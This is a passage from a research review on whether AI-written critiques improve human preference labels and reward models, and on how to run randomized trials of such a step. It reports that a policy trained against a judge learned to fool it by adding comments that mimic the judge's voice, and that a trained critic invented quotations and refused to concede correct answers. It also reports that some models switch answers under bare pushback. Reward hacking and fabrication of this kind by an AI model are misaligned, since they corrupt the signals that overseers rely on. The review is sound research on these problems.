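Participants failed to report the swap in 91% of the 200 trials, and 39 of the 50 never reported one. Wu takes the method from research on "choice blindness", in which people defend choices they never made. In the original experiment, which used photographs of faces, people missed 87% of swaps.

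The explanations suggest that fewer people had really changed their minds. In 21% of trials the explanation described the swapped-in answer, so the participant had apparently adopted it. In 34.5% it matched the answer the participant had originally chosen, and in 35.5% it was too vague to match either. Some participants may have skimmed the page and written from memory.

None of these swaps corrupted a preference label, because participants had already recorded their choice and Wu didn't ask for it again. In a pipeline that collects one label and then an explanation, a missed swap would damage the explanation but not the label. The 91% is therefore not an estimate of how many labels are wrong.

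Raters in a critique protocol do give a second label, which makes the finding more relevant there. If Wu had requested a second label, the participants who described their original choice would probably have kept it. On that guess, between 21% and 57% of swaps would have changed the final label, depending on what the participants who gave vague answers did. Wu cites earlier experiments in which swapped choices carried over into people's later choices, so some effect is likely. But Wu's participants saw only one answer on the second page, and a rater who can still see both has a much better chance of noticing a swap.

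A pipeline could produce such a swap by accident. If the software reshuffles the two answers between the first label and the final one, a rater who remembers choosing "the left one" may confirm the wrong answer. The answers should stay on screen in the same positions, and the critique shouldn't tell raters which one they preferred unless the software has checked which one it was.

#### Models in place of raters

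Wu also tested 15 language models as judges. When the models were calmly and falsely told that they had chosen the other answer, nine almost never accepted this, and the other six accepted it in 4% to 33% of cases. For some models, acceptance depended on whether their earlier reasoning was in context. DeepSeek-R1 accepted the false statement 1.5% of the time when it had written out its reasons and 52% when it had given only a choice.

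Wu correctly told each model which answer it had picked, said the other was much better, and suggested reconsidering. Among the 13 models tested with the right wording, the median model switched its answer 91% of the time.

That message is an objection with no reasons in it. If models change their answers after it equally often whether they were right or wrong, their help and harm rates are both 91% and the break-even error rate is 50%. A developer who has models revise labels after a critique should include some objections like this one to measure how much of the revision depends on the critique's content.

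#### Reward models trained on swapped labels

In the last experiment, Wu trained reward models with 86 million and 2 billion parameters on about 160,000 comparisons, after randomly reversing 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the labels. The average score gap between preferred and rejected answers halved when about 16% of the labels were reversed for the smaller model and about 33% for the larger.

Accuracy on held-out comparisons changed much less, falling by 0.9 points with 10% of labels reversed, 2.5 points with 20% and 4.5 points with 30%. It reached chance only at 50%. Wu concludes that a developer who monitors accuracy could miss serious corruption. Wu describes an earlier case in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, where a scoring bug had picked the wrong preferred answer in nearly half of all examples. People found the bug only by inspecting the data months after release.

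But the formula for random flips also predicts stable accuracy, because random errors shrink the gaps without changing their order. Smaller gaps are not much of a problem in themselves, because if every gap halves, a developer can restore the original behavior by halving the penalty λ.

The changes in individual preferences are more worrying than the drop in accuracy. With 10% of labels reversed, the model changed its preference on 11.3% of test pairs, yet accuracy dropped by only 0.9 points. The model went from right to wrong on about 6.1% of pairs and from wrong to right on about 5.2%, by the same arithmetic that separates raters' corrections from their new errors. Some of these changes would occur between any two training runs, and the test labels also contain errors. Still, two reward models with nearly the same accuracy can disagree on many comparisons.

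The correlation between an answer's length and its score also rose, from 0.16 in models trained on clean labels to 0.29 in those trained with 30% of labels reversed. So even random label errors can bias a reward model consistently toward an easy cue, if one is available when the real signal weakens.

Wu then used each reward model to pick the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts. The more corrupted a model's training labels were, the less its picks improved on a random choice, and at 50% corruption the improvement disappeared. The scores each model gave its own picks still rose as the number of candidates grew. Wu measured quality with the reward model trained on uncorrupted labels, so the test measures departure from that model, not whether people would like the answers less. Wu didn't train an assistant with reinforcement learning.

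#### Errors on close pairs

In a further test, Wu chose which 30% of labels to reverse. Reversing labels on the pairs with the smallest score gaps nearly destroyed the signal in both models, while reversing those with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. The smaller model changed its preference on 40% of test pairs in the first case and 23% in the second.

This matters for critiques because raters are most likely to change their minds on close pairs. In Rahman and colleagues' debates, people with low confidence corrected almost twice as many of their wrong answers as people with strong confidence. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) says that errors in preference data are concentrated on complex and ambiguous prompts. A critic's corrections and mistakes may therefore both fall on the labels that matter most.

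However, Wu reversed every label in the chosen group, which is much more extreme than anything raters would do. A modest harm rate on close pairs would cause less damage than the 40% suggests, unless the critic's mistakes were all in the same direction.

### Corrected preferences and newly constructed ones

When a rater switches to the sixty-day answer after finding the clause in the lease, the final label corrects a mistake. The rater always wanted the right figure but was wrong about which answer gave it. When a rater marks down a polite reply after reading a critique that calls it "evasive", the reason for the change is less clear. The rater may have overlooked something they care about, or may have had no view until the critique provided one.

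Ghafouri and colleagues sort responses along these lines into four categories. "Non-attitudes" are answers from people who have no opinion but have to give one. "Constructed preferences" are judgments people form on the spot from whatever comes to mind, and they partly reflect what the person values. Genuine preferences remain stable over time and under different wording. The fourth category covers failures of the task itself, as when a rater misreads the question.

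They applied these categories to 44 cases from the PRISM dataset in which the same person had given the same exchange ratings at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They classed 57% as non-attitudes and 32% as constructed preferences. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 at different times. Another rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 one time and 54 another. The second person may have seen the answer as balanced one time and evasive the other.

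A critique that called the answer evasive would presumably have pushed that person toward the lower score every time. Their ratings would look more consistent, and agreement between raters would look higher if they all read the same critique. But the consistency would come from the critic's choice of what to mention. Ratings that would have varied with the occasion would instead shift in one direction, and averaging over more labels can't remove that shift.

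A team can partly tell whether revised labels reflect the raters' values or the critique they read. It can show raters some of the revised pairs again weeks later, without the critique, and count how many keep the final label. It can also randomly give some raters a critique that makes the best honest case for the other answer. If raters mostly side with whichever critique they saw, the labels reflect the critique more than the raters' values.

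#### The 18.6% figure

When Ghafouri and colleagues filtered out inconsistent annotators, 18.6% of verdicts on harmfulness flipped. These flips reflect a difference in strictness. In a second dataset, PluriHarms, the more consistent half of annotators rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half. Treating everyone's ratings alike therefore made the combined verdict more permissive than it was after filtering.

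The 18.6% figure comes from a simulation that repeatedly drew five annotators and took their majority vote. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the consistent half changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and drawing only from the inconsistent half changed it on 11. If the dataset had 150 prompts, 18.6% would match the sum of the two counts, and keeping only the consistent annotators would have changed about 11% of the verdicts.

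Ghafouri and colleagues' measure of inconsistency is also debatable. It compares how much a person's ratings vary across different prompts on one theme with how much they vary across randomly chosen prompts. Someone who carefully separates dangerous questions about computer security from harmless ones would score as less consistent than someone who calls them all dangerous. Some of the "inconsistent" annotators may therefore have been the more discerning ones, and there are no correct answers to check their ratings against. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether the filter would improve a reward model.

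### The comparison of trained models

McAleese and colleagues say the ideal evaluation of CriticGPT would train one assistant on labels from raters who had critiques and another on labels from raters who did not, but that they did not do this because of the expense. Their assumption that catching more bugs leads to a better assistant may not hold because, as they point out, critics may remove some human biases from labels while adding consistent new ones.

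No one appears to have published this comparison with human raters since. Two studies from 2026 make a similar comparison with a language model as the judge.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested whether a critic helps a weaker model label a stronger model's answers to programming and logic problems as right or wrong. The critic helped in three of five pairs of models, mostly because the judge endorsed fewer wrong answers. A single critique gave nearly all of the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal added nothing measurable. In the two pairs that showed no benefit, the critic was about as good as the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judge checked claims far less often once a critic was present, much as a tired rater might accept critiques unread.

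Elasky and colleagues didn't train any models on the labels, but they argue that endorsing a wrong answer does more harm in training than rejecting a right one, because the first rewards bad reasoning and the second only withholds a reward. This distinction makes sense when a judge scores answers one at a time, but it mostly disappears in preference data, where a wrong label both rewards the worse answer and penalizes the better one.

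In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind used reinforcement learning to train a Gemini model on mathematics problems, with a weaker, fixed Gemini model as judge. In one version the judge saw only the solution. In the other it also saw a critique, and the critic earned reward for getting the solution rejected. The judge never saw the correct answers, which the researchers used only to measure the results.

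| What determined the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| The judge alone | 72.6% |
| The judge after reading a critique | 74.7% |
| The correct answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the correct answers. It made a larger difference later in training, when accuracy stayed near its peak with a critic. Without one, the model learned to fool the judge, for instance by adding comments that imitated the judge's voice, and its accuracy fell while its reward kept rising.

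This is good evidence that critiques can improve a trained model, not just the labels, but weaker evidence for a critique step in a labeling pipeline. The critic was trained alongside the model it criticized, and early experiments with a fixed critic did no better than the judge alone, or did worse. A vendor's raters would normally work with a fixed critic for weeks at a time. The judge also made new judgments throughout training, whereas a team that collects preference labels trains its reward model on them and then uses it to score new answers without critiques.

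The study also gives an example of the biases that worried McAleese and colleagues. Without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favored length. A limit of up to 150 words stopped this, but the critic still learned to quibble over ambiguous wording. It also stopped conceding that correct solutions were correct, even though it was instructed to concede this. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations. A critic trained to change raters' minds could learn the same habits.

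### Training on critiques without changing labels

Several projects report that critiques improved a reward model, but some of them used the critiques themselves as training data, and no rater revised a label. Such results don't measure help or harm rates, though they are easy to mistake for results that do.

In *EnGRICH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained reward models that write a critique of two answers before choosing between them. A model rewarded only for picking the right answer can write a worthless critique, guess, and still earn the reward half the time. Of the 60,000 labeled comparisons, 12,000 had critiques written by people. From those critiques, a second model learned to list the points that a good critique of a given pair should cover. It then checked the reward model's critiques against such lists, including on the 48,000 comparisons that had no human critique. A correct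 choice earned a bonus if the critique covered the right points accurately.

Average accuracy over seven benchmarks was 69.2% with the smaller of two base models and 70.3% with the larger. When the team rewarded only correct choices and valid formatting, the same models averaged 65.9% and 67.4%. Performance also rose as the team increased the number of human critiques from none to 12,000. All 60,000 labels stayed the same, so better labels can't explain that gain.

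Li and colleagues then trained assistants with these reward models. On a test of following precise instructions, the assistant scored 84.8% before training, 83.7% after training with the reward model that had learned from correct choices alone, and 87.1% after training with theirs. The assistant trained with their reward model also did best on two tests of general helpfulness. So there is now a comparison of assistants trained with and without information from human critiques, but it differs from the one McAleese and colleagues described because nobody in it read a critique and reconsidered.

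Critiques used this way still need to be right. Cen and colleagues, whose review stage improved a model for judging video captions, also trained versions of the model on critiques into which a language model had inserted errors. The model trained on good critiques preferred the corrected caption 89.8% of the time. Inaccurate critiques did the most damage, lowering the figure to 47.1%, slightly below chance. The figure was 56.6% with critiques that left out a needed correction and 67.2% with critiques that named a problem but not the fix.

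A team that pays raters to study critiques can train on both the revised labels and the raters' judgments of the critiques. Raters could record whether they accepted or rejected each of the critic's points, and the team could train on those judgments even where the label stayed the same. It should report the effects of the revised labels and the judgments separately, or nobody will be able to tell whether the revised labels were worth collecting.

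### A cheaper comparison

A team that keeps both first and final labels already has two datasets about the same pairs, so it does not need to pay for separate rounds of data collection. It can train one reward model on each dataset with identical settings and compare the models for little more than the cost of computing. The team should use the same pairs for both models, because the usual filters drop different pairs before and after revision, which would otherwise account for some of the difference between the models.

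Overall accuracy is a poor measure for this comparison. In Wu's experiment, reversing 10% of labels lowered accuracy by less than one point. If correcting labels has an effect of similar size, a critique step that makes labels 3 points more accurate might raise the reward model's accuracy by about 0.3 points. Detecting a difference that small between two models that disagree on 10% of pairs would take more than 40,000 test pairs, and few teams can afford that many expert labels.

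A few hundred well-chosen pairs may be more informative. The team can read a sample of critiques, list the most common complaints, and have experts label pairs in which each complaint would be mistaken, such as a correct direct answer and an incorrect hedged one. If the model trained on final labels scores the hedged answer higher much more often than the model trained on first labels does, the critiques have introduced a bias. With 200 such pairs, a fall from 70% to 55% correct would be easy to detect.

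## Running a randomized trial inside a live pipeline

To learn how raters would have worked if nobody had offered them critiques, a team has to decide at random who gets critiques while ordinary work continues, because comparing raters' first and final labels can't show this. Nobody appears to have published such a trial for preference labels, but researchers have run large ones in scientific peer review and primary care.

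### The ICLR peer-review trial

Each paper submitted to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, gets about four reviews from other researchers, who score it and list its weaknesses. In *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned about half of the 44,831 reviews for the 2025 conference to AI feedback. An hour after a reviewer submitted one of these reviews, a system built on Claude Sonnet 3.5 could send private suggestions about vague criticisms, questions that the paper already answered and unprofessional remarks. Reviewers could ignore the suggestions.

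Reviewers updated 26.6% of the reviews that received feedback, compared with 9.4% of those in the control group. Reviewers who had submitted well before the deadline updated more often. Thakkar and colleagues suggest that these reviewers are more organized and engaged, though they also had more time left to make changes.

The 17-point gap slightly overstates the effect. The 26.6% update rate excludes the reviews that were assigned to feedback but never got any (about 16%), mostly because the system found nothing to improve, while the control group still includes its equally good reviews. If reviewers updated the excluded reviews at the control group's rate, the update rate for all reviews assigned to feedback would be 23.9% and the gap 14.5 points. Even if they updated none of them, the gap would be 13 points, so people in a working system clearly do revise when prompted.

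The feedback hardly changed reviewers' scores. Before the authors replied, 8.1% of reviewers with feedback changed at least one score, compared with 7.5% of the control group, or about one extra changed score for every thirty extra updates. The average change in scores did not differ significantly between the groups. During the rebuttal period, authors wrote 6% more in response to reviewers in the feedback group, and those reviewers wrote 5.5% more back. Slightly more of these reviewers changed a score then, 31.7% compared with 30.6% of the control group. Of the papers with at least one review in the feedback group, 32.3% were accepted, compared with 30.8% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

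The trial doesn't rule out that critiques can change judgments. The system had no access to the scores, and its instructions were to leave comments about scores alone. Telling raters that they preferred the wrong answer is a much more direct challenge.

The trial also can't show whether the scores became more accurate, because research papers have no known correct scores to compare them with. The best evidence of improvement comes from two AI researchers who compared earlier and later versions of 100 reviews without knowing which was which. They preferred the later version 89% of the time. But Thakkar and colleagues had picked reviews whose writers adopted more than 60% of the suggestions, so the result indicates that following the advice made reviews better written. Reviewers who updated their reviews also became more confident than those who didn't, but they had chosen to update, so randomization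 doesn't rule out other differences between the two groups.

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?*, surveyed 51 of the reviewers and interviewed nine. Of those surveyed, 78% said they had intended to revise and 57% said they had done so. The second figure is more than double the revision rate in the trial, so the volunteers were probably unusually engaged. They mostly added explanations or clarified their wording, and one reported changing some language but no decisions. Several resented criticism of work they considered finished. More experienced reviewers revised less often, but this result may be due to chance because the researchers tested several background factors on a small sample. A vendor's experienced annotators could well react the same way to a critique that arrives after they have committed to a label.

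How much people revise also depends on the setting. *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale* (2026) found that giving preprint authors AI feedback raised the number of revisions over the next month by 12.55%. Authors seldom revise that soon, so this came to one extra revision per 200 papers. A vendor that reports only the relative increase could make a very small response look impressive.

### A clinical trial that measured errors

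*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) describes a trial that comes closer to what a labeling team needs. It took place at Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi. Software built on GPT-4o read clinicians' notes during each visit and rated their decisions green, yellow or red. Clinicians had to acknowledge a red alert but could leave the decision unchanged. Penda randomly gave half the clinicians in each clinic access to the alerts. For the others, the software ran silently and recorded the alerts it would have shown. Independent physicians then judged a sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had seen alerts.

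Clinicians with the alerts made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, drops of 5.5 and 7.2 percentage points. These figures imply that clinicians without alerts made errors, by the physicians' standard, in about a third of diagnoses and more than half of treatments. When first decisions are wrong that often, even a procedure with a substantial harm rate can reduce errors overall. Korom and colleagues found no case in which the software's advice directly harmed a patient, but they don't report how often an alert turned a right decision into a wrong one.

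The physicians judged written records, so better note-taking may account for part of the improvement. They agreed only modestly about what counted as an error, with kappas between 0.22 and 0.29. Patients in the two groups were about equally likely to say afterwards that they didn't feel better. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

The timing of the benefit matters for planning a labeling trial. During the first month, treatment errors fell by only 4.3%, which could have been chance, and clinicians often left red alerts unresolved. Penda then coached clinicians and told each one how they ranked on resolving red alerts. It had also made the software faster. The 13% reduction was measured after these changes, so it reflects the software and the changes together.

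A labeling trial should include whatever training raters would get in production. A vendor shouldn't rank raters by how often they act on critiques, because raters can raise that number by accepting every critique.

### Three arms for preference labels

The equivalent trial for preference labels needs three arms. In the first, raters label each comparison once, as usual. In the second, they label it, reread it without a critique, and label it again. In the third, they read a critique between the two labels. The difference between the first and third arms is what a developer would gain by adding critiques, and the difference between the second and third is how much of that gain comes from the critiques rather than from rereading.

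Everything else should be the same across the three arms, including the mix of comparisons, the hourly pay and the auditors, who shouldn't know which arm a label came from. The team should freeze the critic during the trial and make any change to the guidelines in all three arms on the same day. If the vendor pays per task, the critique arm needs a higher rate to keep hourly pay equal. Otherwise its careful raters may leave, and the arms will no longer contain similar people.

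The critic should run silently in the first two arms, as Penda's software did for its control group. The team then knows which comparisons the critic would have objected to, and can compare how raters label them with and without seeing the critique. McAleese and colleagues lacked this comparison when they rechecked "flawless" answers.

Running the critic silently also makes an effect easier to detect. Suppose the critic flags 30% of comparisons and raises accuracy on those from 55% to 65%, leaving accuracy on the rest unchanged. Overall accuracy then rises by 3 points. Detecting the 10-point rise on flagged comparisons takes about 370 flagged labels per arm, or roughly 1,240 total labels per arm. Detecting the 3-point rise over all comparisons can take more than twice as many.

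The team still has to report the result for all comparisons, since raters may take the absence of a critique as approval and stop looking for flaws. It should also have the critic assess the two answers rather than the rater's choice. Penda's alerts depended on what the clinician had written, so once clinicians learned from the alerts, visits with alerts were no longer comparable between the groups.

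#### Critiques that the team knows are wrong

A good critic may make too few mistakes to show how raters respond to them. The critique arm should therefore include some critiques that the team knows are wrong, preferably real mistakes the critic made on earlier batches. The team should attach these critiques only to gold items and keep those items out of the training data, so that labels from misled raters don't train the reward model. It should tell raters at the start that some critiques are wrong, and it should not dock their pay for believing one.

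Three items with false critiques per rater may be enough. If 186 raters start out right three-quarters of the time, they will have about 420 chances to abandon a correct label, enough to measure a harm rate of 20% to within about 4 points. If false critiques are much more common than that, raters may learn to distrust the critic, and the trial will measure their response to a worse critic than the one the developer plans to use. For the same reason, these items should not count toward the critic's overall *d*.

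### What to measure

The main endpoint should be the accuracy of final labels on gold items with natural flaws, compared between arms. The change from first to final label within the critique arm can mislead in either direction. Suppose raters are right 75% of the time under usual practice. Raters who know a critique is coming may get careless, so that their first labels are 72% right and their final ones 78%. The critiques then seem to add 6 points but really add 3. If raters instead learn from earlier critiques, their first labels may be 77% right and their final ones 79%, so the critiques seem to add 2 points but really add 4.

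The help and harm rates are still worth calculating, in both the second-look and critique arms, because they explain the main result. A gain of zero could mean that raters ignored the critiques or that the corrections and new errors canceled out, and these problems call for different remedies.

Time per label matters because the developer could spend the same money on more labels. When errors are random and comparisons are close, the information a label gives a reward model is roughly proportional to (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the label's accuracy. Going from 75% to 78% therefore makes each label worth about 25% more:

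$$\left(\frac{2\times0.78-1}{2\times0.75-1}\right)^2 = \left(\frac{0.56}{0.50}\right)^2 \approx 1.25$$

If a label normally takes four minutes and a critique step adds more than one, the added time is better used to collect extra labels. This holds only for random errors, because extra labels won't correct errors that consistently lean in one direction, and critiques might.

The last endpoint is how well a reward model trained on each arm's labels performs on gold items that none of the models saw in training. All arms should label the same comparisons, and the team should train each model several times to see how much the results vary by chance.

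A team can also ask people which of the resulting assistants they prefer, but this takes many judgments. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives an approximation. If people prefer one assistant with probability ½ + δ, a 90% chance of detecting the preference requires about 2.63/δ² judgments, excluding ties. A preference of 52% to 48% would take about 6,600. Lee argues that many inconclusive comparisons were too small, so a team that collects 500 judgments and finds no difference hasn't shown that critiques make no difference to the assistant.

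Lee also recommends estimating δ from a pilot of 30 to 100 judgments, which seems too small for planning. In Lee's example, 50 judgments give a preference of 56%, which implies a full study of 731 judgments. But the 95% confidence interval on that pilot runs from about 42% to 70%, so the right size could be from under 100 judgments to many thousands. It's safer to decide what difference would be worth paying for and size the study to detect it.

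### How many labels the trial needs

Suppose raters are right on 75% of natural gold items under usual practice, and the developer would adopt critiques if they raised this to 78%. With the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the rise, each arm needs

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.75\times0.25+0.78\times0.22)}{(0.78-0.75)^2} \approx 3{,}130$$

labels, provided that the labels are independent.

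They won't be, because some raters are better than others. A hundred labels from one person say less about raters in general than one label from each of a hundred people. If the team assigns whole raters to arms, it has to multiply the sample by what statisticians call the design effect,

$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

where *m* is the number of labels per rater and ρ is the correlation between labels by the same rater. With 100 labels per rater and a correlation of 0.05, the multiplier is 1 + 99 × 0.05 = 5.95, and each arm needs about 18,600 labels from 186 raters. As *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) explains, confidence intervals widen by the square root of the multiplier. Here an analyst who forgot about it would publish intervals less than half as wide as they should be.

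All 18,600 labels must be on gold items, although many raters can label the same items. If one comparison in ten is a gold item, each rater must label 1,000 comparisons to supply 100 gold labels. At five minutes per comparison, that takes about two weeks of full-time work.

Spreading the work over more people reduces the total considerably.

| Gold labels per rater | Multiplier | Gold labels per arm | Raters per arm |
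|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.95 | 6,100 | 305 |
| 50 | 3.45 | 10,800 | 216 |
| 100 | 5.95 | 18,600 | 186 |
| 400 | 20.95 | 65,600 | 164 |

The last column can never fall below about 157 (3,130 × 0.05), so a vendor with 100 raters per arm can't reach the target by having those raters label for longer.

#### Is 0.05 the right correlation?

When a label is either right or wrong, the correlation ρ is the variance of raters' true accuracy divided by *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is their average accuracy. At 75% accuracy, a correlation of 0.05 means that raters' true accuracies have a standard deviation of about 10 points, so most fall between 65% and 85%. In a carefully screened workforce with a standard deviation of 5 points, the correlation would be about 0.013, and 7,300 labels would be enough.

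*Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* gives a typical intraclass correlation of 0.01 to 0.10 for trials that assign whole clinical sites or teaching programs. With 100 labels per rater, that range corresponds to 6,200 to 34,100 labels per arm. The correlation can be much higher for subjective ratings. In *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026), three annotators rated emojis that language models had produced for sentences, and differences between the annotators accounted for 29.1% of the random variation. At that correlation, each arm would need about 93,000 labels. The correlation should be much lower for gold items with a checkable answer, since a rater who scores everything generously can still know which answer is better.

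A team can calculate ρ from its existing gold labels rather than guess it. It can also use those labels to pair raters of similar accuracy, then assign one rater from each pair to each arm. If past accuracy explains half of the variation between raters, the 18,600 falls to about 11,000.

#### Smaller effects and early stopping

These figures are for comparing critiques with usual practice. If one of the 3 points comes from rereading, the critique arm beats the second-look arm by 2 points, 78% to 76%. Detecting that difference takes about 6,950 independent labels per arm before applying the multiplier, more than twice as many as the comparison with usual practice.

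The team should fix the size of the trial in advance. If the team tests the results after each of five weekly batches and stops at the first significant result, a useless critique step has about a 14% chance of looking effective instead of 5%.

### Assigning raters or assigning items

The trial can instead randomly assign items to arms, so that every rater sees a critique on some comparisons and none on others. Each rater's skill then affects all the arms equally and mostly cancels out. If critiques help all raters by about the same amount, this design needs roughly 3,000 labels per arm, about a sixth as many as a trial that assigns raters.

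When the same raters work with and without critiques, they can learn from the critiques what to look for. A rater who has read ten critiques about misquoted notice periods will start checking notice periods on every lease. That improves the labels in the arms without critiques, so the trial underestimates the benefit of critiques.

In medical trials, contamination occurs when people in the control group receive the treatment under test. *A scoping review of the problems and solutions associated with contamination* found that this typically happened to about one in eight people in the control groups of mental health trials. A common cause was that the same clinician treated both groups, much as the same rater would work in every arm here. Assigning whole groups to a single arm can reduce contamination, but *Key considerations for designing, conducting and analysing a cluster randomized trial*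 advises researchers to assign individuals wherever possible. Magill, Ismail and colleagues (2015), in *Addressing treatment contamination in the design and analysis of trials*, predicted that assigning groups would be more efficient only when contamination is high, outcomes within each group are modestly correlated and the groups are small.

By that rule, a labeling trial should usually randomize items rather than raters, because the 100 labels from a single rater form a large group. If raters carry over a share *c* of the benefit to items without critiques, the measured effect shrinks to 1 − *c* of its true size, and the trial needs 1/(1 − *c*)² times as many labels. A carryover of one-eighth raises the requirement by 31%. Randomizing raters would need fewer labels only if carryover exceeded about 60%.

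But carryover may be that large when people work with a critic for weeks. During Penda's trial, the share of visits in which the first check came back red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who saw alerts, and stayed between 45% and 50% among the others. By the end, the last check was red in about 20% of visits in the first group and 40% in the second. So roughly half to three-quarters of the final gap existed before the clinician had seen an alert on that visit. This estimate is rough because the ratings are the software's own and not confirmed errors. If Penda had switched alerts on and off visit by visit, it could have missed most of this benefit, and including more visits would not have fixed that.

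The ICLR trial's design suggests a way to measure both what raters learn from critiques and the immediate effect of seeing one. Thakkar and colleagues divided papers into three equal groups, in which none, half or all of the reviews were to receive feedback. A labeling team could do the same with raters, so that some never see critiques, some see them on a random half of their items, and some always do. Suppose accuracy is 75% among raters who never see critiques. Among those who see them half the time, it is 76.5% on items without a critique and 78% on items with one. Learning then accounts for 1.5 points, and seeing a critique on the current item accounts for another 1.5.

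Measuring the learning effect still requires comparing raters with each other, which takes many raters. A team with only a few dozen should randomize items instead, keep the trial short, and treat the result as a lower estimate if the critiques seem to be teaching raters something. A team with several hundred has enough to randomize raters, and should do so if it plans to use critiques for months.

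### Signs of failure

A trial can fail to support critiques in several ways, and the pattern of results usually suggests why.

**If critiques lead to more revisions but no more accuracy**, they are persuasive without being informative enough. Suppose that in both two-label arms, 75% of first labels and 76% of final labels are right, but raters revise 6% of labels after a second look and 20% after a critique. If every comparison has only two possible labels, the help rate is 14% after a second look and 42% after a critique, and the harm rate is about 3% and 13%, respectively. The team could raise the critic's threshold for objecting or replace its verdicts with quoted evidence.

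**Gains that fade by week four.** This can be good or bad news, depending on which labels changed. Suppose that in week one raters are 70% accurate under usual practice, and that critiques raise accuracy from 70% to 76% in the critique arm. Week four could look like any of these:

| Usual practice | Critique arm, first labels | Critique arm, final labels | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 77% | 77% | 77% | Practice has replaced the critiques |
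| 70% | 76% | 76% | The critiques taught raters what to look for |
| 70% | 70% | 70% | Raters have stopped reading them, or the critic no longer suits the answers |
| 70% | 64% | 70% | Raters are leaving the work to the critic |

In the second row the critiques worked, and the team might now show them only to new raters. Someone who looked only at the change from first to final label would wrongly conclude that the critiques had stopped working. One poor week isn't enough to diagnose any of this, because in a six-week trial with 186 raters per arm and 100 gold labels each, the difference between arms in a single week is uncertain by about 3 points either way. It's better to compare the first two weeks with the last two.

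If critiques improve accuracy only on planted items, either raters make fewer mistakes on natural items, leaving less to correct, or the critic is worse at natural flaws. The team can distinguish these explanations by applying the help and harm rates from the planted items to the natural error rate. With a help rate *h* of 0.50, a harm rate *d* of 0.10 and a natural error rate of 20%, critiques should add 2 points on natural items. If they do, the rates carried over, and the planted items overstated the benefit because raters make more mistakes on them. If accuracy falls by 3 points instead, the rates are different on natural items, and the team should look at which natural flaws the critic misses and which good answers it wrongly criticizes.

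Raters who accept false critiques about as often as true ones aren't checking them. If they also spend very little time on each critique, the cause may be the time limit or the pay. If they take plenty of time, they may lack the expertise to judge the critic's claims, in which case paying them to read for longer won't help.

If more raters leave one arm than another, those who remain may be faster, more compliant or better paid elsewhere in the project, and any of these could produce a difference in accuracy between arms. The team should analyze every rater's labels in the arm the rater was assigned to, even if the rater ignored the critiques. It should also check whether the raters who left one arm had been less accurate before the trial than those who left the others.
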